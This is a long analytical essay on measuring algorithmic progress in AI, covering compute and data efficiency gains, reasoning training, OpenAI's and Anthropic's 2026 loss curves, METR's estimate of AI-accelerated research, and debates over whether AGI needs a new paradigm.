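Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 15 months. For language, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The computation actually used for training grew by a factor of about 10 million in roughly the same period, so on a logarithmic scale better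 methods would account for nearly 40 percent of the progress.

Ho and colleagues worked from published results rather than rerunning the old methods. They credited algorithms with any improvement that the size of the models and datasets could not explain. But newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

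### Two changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues at first could not account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by combining the effects of individual inventions. The changes they tested in ablation experiments together improved efficiency less than 10-fold. From other papers, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested would add less than another factor of 10. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

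They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without the main refinements made after 2017. The two transformers improved at nearly the same rate as computation grew, so the later refinements save about the same factor at every budget. Only the advantage over the LSTM grew with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues put that advantage at about 77 times for the budgets of 2017, and extended their curves to estimate what each change was worth by 2023:

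| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's for dividing a budget | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically, and the benefit of each depends on scale. The larger one dates from 2017. On this reconstruction, ideas from after 2019 reduced pretraining compute by a factor of less than 10, and the most valuable of them corrected a mistake about how to scale.

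The weak point is the extrapolation from small networks to compute budgets many orders of magnitude larger. If the saving grows as a power of computation, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of 2.2 over seven orders of magnitude. The LSTM was also a plain one-layer network of the kind used before 2017, so part of its disadvantage may come from a lack of later refinement. On the other hand, counting operations leaves out the transformer's advantage of processing a whole passage at once.

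Their total is lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but higher than the roughly 2,200 that would remain after Whitfill's correction. The two approaches may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

When the value of an idea depends on the budget, its share of the credit for progress depends on whether the idea or the budget is counted first. Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 10 at an old budget and by 40 at a budget 1,000 times larger. A laboratory that adopts the method and moves to the larger budget multiplies its effective compute by 40,000. Counting the method first credits it with a factor of 10 and the budget with 4,000, while counting the budget first credits the budget with 1,000 and the method with 40. On a logarithmic scale, the method's share is 22 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second, and no measurement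 could show which order is right.

The choice of reference method can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Suppose researchers had stopped looking for improvements after inventing the transformer, while budgets kept growing at that rate. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the 0.2 power of computation (an invented figure), measured efficiency would rise by about a third every year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to the original transformer.

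No single number can separate the transformer's contribution as an idea from that of scale, but we can estimate how much longer the same progress would have taken without it. At 4.1-fold growth a year, budgets take a little over four years to grow by a factor of 352. If the extrapolation holds, LSTMs could have matched the transformers of 2023 with the budgets of about 2027. That is a large delay for the absence of one invention to cause, but it would not have prevented the progress. The estimate applies only to pretraining loss, since nobody has shown that an LSTM with the same loss would have the same abilities.

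In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, describes a way to reduce the problem. He asks whether AI systems that improve their own software could dramatically speed up progress while computing hardware hardly grows, so savings that appear only with more hardware should not count.

In an example Davidson invented, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, the usual calculation divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ to get an efficiency gain of about 3.3. Davidson would instead use the 2026 recipe to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the new ideas improve efficiency by a factor of 2.5 when training compute is held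 fixed, and the rest of the 3.3 came from using them at larger scale.

Davidson guesses that companies compare each recipe with a recent one, in which case scale would inflate their figures only a little. Scale inflates figures much more when the comparison spans a decade and starts from an LSTM. But companies have not published their measurements.

### Better data against better models

Gundlach and colleagues left the gains from better training data out of their total because they considered the available estimates, a factor of 3 at most, too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured those gains directly. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text. They did this at several budgets up to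 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/30,000 of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model, and included changes to the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and several internal components. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to much larger collections drawn from the whole web. For some of the later collections, developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model's performance, and kept only those.

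Because the training text varied, Patel and Han could not fairly compare the models by their loss on a fixed dataset. They instead used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for data and for recipes explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

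If the gains multiply, the computation needed fell about 44-fold in six years. Cunningham and colleagues' 700-fold figure for reaching GPT-2's loss covers one more year and uses a different measure, and the size of the gap shows how much the choice of measure matters. Benchmarks may also overstate the benefit of the newer data, because a filter that selects pages for raising scores could help with multiple-choice questions more than with anything else.

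Budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year grow about 4,750-fold in six years. Combining that growth with these results gives a rough breakdown of the increase in effective compute from 2019 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for about 69 percent of the increase, better data for about 20 percent and better model recipes for about 11 percent. This assumes that what Patel and Han measured on small models also holds for large ones, and they give reasons why their measurements could be too high or too low for large models.

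Better data may matter less for large models. A small network has little capacity, so it gains a lot when developers remove poor text. A large one can learn from much more text, but strict filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

Model design probably matters more at large scale than the factor of 3.7 implies. Patel and Han argue that its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As networks, text passages and groups of chips get bigger, parameter changes can become uncontrollably large or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Much architecture research removes these obstacles. For example, FlashAttention computes the links between tokens while moving much less data in memory, and the mixture of experts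 design uses only part of the network for each token.

Work of this kind raises C, not A, in the formula for effective compute. If a laboratory solves a stability problem, it can run a training job ten times larger, and this counts as a tenfold increase in scale. The 69 percent attributed to larger budgets therefore includes the results of a good deal of research, though mostly on problems researchers could already see.

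Small improvements added up in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the contest's history. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4 percent each. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each one percent gain in speed, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. According to the interviews, most of the time went into ideas that failed.

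The contest measures time on particular machines rather than FLOP, so some of the gain comes from faster software. It is also a selective example, because people who are ranked by small gains will submit small gains. But it shows that a 33-fold improvement is possible without any discovery as big as the transformer.

### Reasoning training

None of these decompositions covers reasoning training, which became important in 2024. In reasoning training, a pretrained model writes several long attempts at each problem in a set whose answers software can check, such as mathematics or programming problems. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats on many more problems.

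Reinforcement learning is decades old, and researchers already knew that language models often answer better when they write out intermediate steps. Around 2024, they learned that rewarding correct answers, at large scale and with a strong pretrained model, makes the written reasoning much better.

The method depends on scale for a simple reason, since a model can learn from success only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being right, at least one will be right for about 96 percent of problems, and training has something to reward. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, that happens for fewer than 1 problem in 1,000, and nearly all the computation is wasted. (The numbers are invented.)

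Pretraining loss does not capture capability gained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rose a great deal between the two models when measured by capability, but hardly changed when measured by loss.

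Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two are indexes, one of mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked which best predicted later results, mainly over the following six months.

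On the first three measures, separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit the data best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not trained models for these conditions. Its data also went back only about a year before reasoning models, so it might not reveal a change.

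The pattern suggests that the gain was large where developers could check answers automatically, and possibly smaller elsewhere. The cause is unclear. Within a few months, developers spent more on reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and users paid for more computation per answer. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

Reasoning training was both an idea and a new way to use computation. It counts as an idea because OpenAI's larger pretrained model of early 2025, GPT-4.5, did not bring the same gains through size alone. It was not the sort of discovery expected by people who thought AGI would need new principles, because it applied a known learning method to a system that scaling had made good enough to benefit.

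If much of the gain came from moving computation into reinforcement learning, part of the acceleration can happen only once. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent of a fixed training budget increases the computation spent on it 50-fold. Doubling that amount would then take the entire budget, unless the budget grows.

### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

Pretraining progress sped up again in 2026 after seeming to slow. OpenAI published its models' loss on a fixed set of text from its own code, unseen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

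Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the data, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times. The steeper line also covers less than a year.

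Some of the change could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and loss is an average per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, its loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token but 0.6 when it is two. A switch to longer tokens would raise the loss per token of an equally good model. This could make the trend from 2023 to 2025 look flatter than it was, but it would not by itself make the loss fall in 2026.

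OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The test text is code, so training on a larger share of code might also lower the loss without improving the model as much in other subjects.

If the acceleration is real, it has at least three possible causes. OpenAI may have found unusually good new pretraining methods, AI systems may have sped up the company's research, or it may have fixed a problem that had kept it from using larger budgets and the results of two years of ordinary research.

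gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argued for delayed scaling. OpenAI, gw wrote, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research. Five or six months passed between Spud and the newest models, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four, so there was time for further increases in scale. gw did not claim to know that this was the cause, but thought other explanations should have to beat it.

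A delay alone can make a chart of loss against date show a plateau and then a steep drop. Suppose that each year research makes training 2.5 times as efficient and the available compute triples, so effective compute should grow 7.5-fold. If all of a company's large runs fail for two years, its models don't improve, and the first run that works uses 56 times the effective compute of the last successful one. The loss then drops steeply, although neither ideas nor chips arrived any faster than before.

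The earlier part of OpenAI's record fits this account. A fall of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026 amounts to about 0.07, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. The slow rate that makes 2026 look fast therefore roughly averages one early drop and a long plateau. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, and GPT-5.5 have similar scores. This suggests that by early 2025 OpenAI could already get part of the later improvement from a larger model, but did not want to keep paying for it.

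There is less public evidence for a burst of new pretraining methods. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he does not think it has happened yet. But OpenAI does not publish its methods, so an important idea could be behind the 2026 figures without outsiders knowing.

### Comparing loss with abilities, and OpenAI with Anthropic

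Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, provides a partial check on these explanations. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

This is roughly what delayed scaling predicts, since a company that had no plateau should have no large backlog to use up. Delayed scaling at OpenAI does not explain why Anthropic's loss began to improve faster at all. That smaller change might come from bigger budgets, better research or chance.

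The levels of the two curves cannot be compared, because the companies tested their models on different text and Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), which lowers the loss per token without making the model better. The shape of each curve is more informative, provided that each company kept its test and tokenizer constant or corrected for changes.

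The acceleration in OpenAI's loss also has no clear counterpart in general measures of ability. According to Techkoll, METR found no break at that time in either the ECI or its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Better use of these tokens can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss.

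In a note that had less review than its reports, METR suggests a possible explanation: OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of output tokens while its pretraining did not improve, and pretraining contributed more in 2026. Overall progress could then be fairly smooth even though the pace of pretraining progress changed. Kaplan's figures support the first part of this explanation, because they show large gains on the ECI from large-scale reinforcement learning with almost no change in loss.

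If the hypothesis is right, the sevenfold acceleration applies to one source of progress, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving overall. Capability indices need not speed up by a similar factor.

### How much AI contributes to AI research

The possibility that AI itself sped up research is best documented at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation. METR staff examined internal benchmark results, data on training computation and staffing, and records of how employees used AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

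METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

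METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If contributions simply add, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without its help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

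Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80 percent figure is a judgement by people who saw that evidence, and there is no published calculation for readers to check.

The public part of the data can be interpreted in other ways. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Either the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

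The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, during this period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, but he thought the unreleased models in METR's data ruled that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same data and found that it also fitted a jump at Mythos plus a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope.

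nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun that year, later proposed a different cause. OpenAI's models had sped up about twofold on the ECI in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but did show a similar one in late 2025. People credit OpenAI's acceleration to reasoning training because AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it. nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's should not have the same cause, arriving a year later.

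This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, because it accounts for the similar size of the two changes without any contribution from AI. METR had data on computation for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it could test part of this alternative, but readers cannot see what it found. The two explanations could also both be true, with reasoning training causing the change in late 2025 and AI assistance sustaining it in 2026. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start.

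Experiments on individual researchers and programmers also have problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, cites a randomized trial in which AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. Newer models seem to speed them up, but METR now considers this type of trial unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial probably understated the benefit. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

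METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a NanoGPT speedrun record from March 2026 that people had already optimized heavily. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then. But a heavily optimized program is hard to improve, and Anthropic was using newer models in October.

AI assistance makes it even harder to separate ideas from scale. A company that runs thousands of AI agents to search for better training methods is using computation to produce algorithmic progress. This approach seems well suited to the kinds of improvement that have mattered most since 2019. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many improvements in training data by trial and error, training models on different text and measuring the results. It is less clear that such a search would find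 something like the transformer, whose value is hard to see in small experiments.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The explanations for the 2026 acceleration lead to different expectations about data that the companies already have or could collect.

| Explanation | Loss against training computation | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed scaling and two years of ordinary research | Much larger runs, with the usual yearly gains in efficiency | Returns to the long-run rate once the backlog is gone |
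| A major new idea in pretraining | A much lower or steeper curve, mostly due to one or two changes | Slows after the idea spreads, unless its value grows with scale |
| Research sped up by AI | A lower curve, due to many changes that AI systems helped find | Stays steep, or becomes steeper as the systems improve |
| An artefact of measurement | No break when researchers use other text and correct for tokenizers | Depends on the test |

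The most useful additional information would be how much computation OpenAI used to train each model in its series. If the models since February 2026 used, say, 50 times as much as their predecessors, delayed scaling would explain a good part of the fall. If they used about the same amount, the gain must have come from methods or data. Davidson proposes training a model with the 2026 methods and data but only as much computation as in 2025, which would then show how much of the improvement exists without the larger scale.

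To find out whether progress came from one major idea or many small ones, a company would have to remove changes from its current recipe one at a time and retrain each time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small networks. It would need to do this at several compute budgets, because a test at a small budget could miss the changes that matter most. Training both old and new recipes on both old and new data, as Patel and Han did, would show whether their ratio of data gains to model gains holds at larger scale.

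Evidence about AI's contribution would have to come from research records. If people discovered most of the methods used in 2026 during the previous two years, and OpenAI was only late to apply them, AI agents can have contributed little to them. If most of the methods were discovered in the months after capable agents arrived, and the records show that agents proposed or tested them, METR's explanation for Anthropic becomes more plausible for OpenAI too.

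Measuring loss per character on a shared collection of unpublished text would remove the tokenizer problem from comparisons between companies. Capability scores at a fixed number of output tokens would help test METR's hypothesis about the missing break, because they would separate a model's skill at prediction from its ability to use a longer answer. Companies would also have to report how much computation they spent on reinforcement learning and when, because nostalgebraist's explanation of the Anthropic trend depends on both.

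## Does AGI still need a new paradigm?

Almost all the progress since 2019 has come within a single paradigm, or basic way of building AI. Developers train a large transformer to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. This rapid progress does not show that the method can reach AGI, and in 2025 most respondents to a survey of AI researchers doubted that it could.

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Seventy-six percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The 475 survey respondents, about two thirds of them academics, were not a random sample of the field. People with very different views could also have answered "unlikely", including those who expect AGI to take fifty modest improvements and no great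 discovery and those who think deep learning is a dead end. The panel published its report in March 2025, when reasoning training was only months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether it counted as a current approach.

### What the critics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, did as much as anyone to show the value of scale. In November 2025, he said on Patel's podcast that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field had now returned to research, "just with big computers". The AI news site Transformer quotes this view in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Sutskever also argued on the podcast that models generalize much worse than people, and he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises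 for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like a more extreme version of the first.

Sutskever accepted that evolution gives people a head start in vision and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, they probably have a better way of learning. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what is relevant in the human world. This explains face recognition better than it explains programming, although people did design programming languages to suit human minds.

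Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks AI systems need a world model, which predicts how the world will change if the system acts. He doubts that predicting raw data is a good way to get one, because most details of a video, such as the movement of each leaf, are unpredictable and unimportant. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns what it observes into a compressed description and predicts the next description instead of the next pixels. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

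LeCun has also argued that language models must fail at long tasks because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

With e at one in a thousand and n at 10,000, P is about 0.005 percent. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes, which is part of why they can now write long proofs.

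His broader claim about world models is harder to judge, because predicting text can produce a world model, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that the model is sound. Transformer describes two experiments that illustrate this. Researchers trained a small GPT-type model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Other researchers trained transformers to give nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, but found that the map they had learned contained nonsensical routes.

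Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for its lessons about AI safety, expects AGI to use a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, which nobody has yet worked out. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he emphasised that humanity invented language, science and technology with no one to imitate, whereas language models learn from the record of those inventions. He therefore expects language models to stop short of AGI. The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that AGI requires it.

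François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made the most testable version of the case. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and generalization difficulty measures how much the task differs from what the system has practised. If two systems with negligible priors reach the same skill at a game, one after 10 hours and the other after 10,000, the first counts as 1,000 times as intelligent on that task. Under this definition, a developer can raise a system's skill to any level with enough training data without making the system more intelligent.

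These critics disagree about the remedy, but their complaints overlap a good deal. People become competent at unfamiliar things after little experience, whereas models do best where developers can supply huge numbers of examples or check answers automatically. Much important work allows neither, because each case is different and the results take months to appear. If scaling mainly extends the range of things a model has practised, some work will always fall outside that range, and learning it as people do will take a new method. This argument is stronger than a list of failures, such as the one Marcus made in 2018, because it explains why success on tests might not carry over to other work.

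### The ARC benchmarks

Chollet built the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure this ability. The tasks rely on simple knowledge that almost everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. The final tests use problems that developers have not seen.

| Version | What a system has to do | Earlier scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% to 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
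| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several rules that interact | 24.03% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, set-up adapted to the model) |

The ARC-AGI-1 results support Chollet's claim that progress required a new idea, not just more scale. Pretraining grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the score rose by only about 5 points. The large gain came with reasoning training, and Chollet said at the time that more computation for GPT-4 would not have produced it. However, researchers found this new idea within the existing paradigm and soon enough to prevent a long delay.

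Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 test in this year's contest. Their programs run offline, and the gains came from symbolic reasoning and from adapting a system while it works on a puzzle. This is evidence that method matters as well as scale, since the contestants did not have a frontier laboratory's computers.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as tests of passive intelligence and the third as a test of adapting on the fly. The third gives no instructions, and its score depends partly on how few actions a system needs, which brings it closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

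Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in the official harness. In one game, no frontier model had solved any level beyond the first. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long, the model solved all six levels. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7 percent, in a run that cost $26,000, with a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the same model scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness.

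Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. The harness only preserves the model's own reasoning, so most of the puzzle-solving ability must already have been in the model. The model did need help with memory that people do not need, but that help was ordinary engineering, and it apparently fixed most of a failure that had looked like an inability to learn from experience.

High scores still don't show that the models are intelligent in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by experience, and a frontier model has been trained on a large part of what people have written, probably including a great deal about ARC puzzles. Nobody has a good way to measure that experience. The benchmarks also can't show that a system learns efficiently over months, since each game is short. High scores do show that current methods can handle small unfamiliar problems, which many people in 2019 expected to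 require different methods.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is a test on tasks closer to paid work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may take much less time than h.

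The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, puts it at about a work week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. This difference is not surprising, because estimates for long tasks are imprecise. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, it had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

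The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, a bias the analysis did not test.

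Even METR's own staff have found it difficult to forecast from this measure. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March, she had decided that this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure was close to her original guess, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

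If the critics are right, progress on checkable tasks should carry over poorly to other work, and there is some evidence that it does. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

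Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap in data from inside OpenAI and Google. He measured the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the central estimates for real work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark figure was therefore 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's.

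Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27-hour horizon is for a 50 percent success rate. If b is 1, the horizon at 80 percent is a quarter of that, or just under 7 hours, which is about 34 times OpenAI's figure. Results at a high success threshold also depend heavily on how many tasks are impossible. If 15 percent of what employees ask for is impossible as stated, a model must succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

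Even so, a factor of 30 is a large difference, and it fits Sutskever's comparison with the student who has practised too narrowly. But it doesn't establish that closing the gap needs a new paradigm. If horizons on messy work start lower but double at a similar rate, about every 3.6 months, a factor of 34 is a delay of about a year and a half. If they grow much more slowly, the critics have a good case. Naam reports that from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations, but that is only four months of data from one company.

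### Proofs with new ideas in them

AI mathematics is the strongest evidence against the claim that scaled systems can only recombine what they have read. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, made that claim to the publication Transformer. He compared a language model to a dense net that more data and parameters make denser without closing all the holes. He thinks truly new concepts need a symbolic system alongside the model.

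In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. At that stage, a sceptic could still say that the model had found an unexpected connection between things people already knew.

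The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe this way. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every item needs one of several labels, and each rule links two items so that the label on one determines the label on the other. If all the rules can hold together, one can easily solve the puzzle by trying each label on one item and following the rules from there. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is extremely hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can. If he was right, many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately.

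OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, including a proof of a statement that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving. Her husband quotes messages with her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area use codes, which lengthen a label so that a test can detect cheating by reading only a few places. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code", different from the two that specialists knew. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

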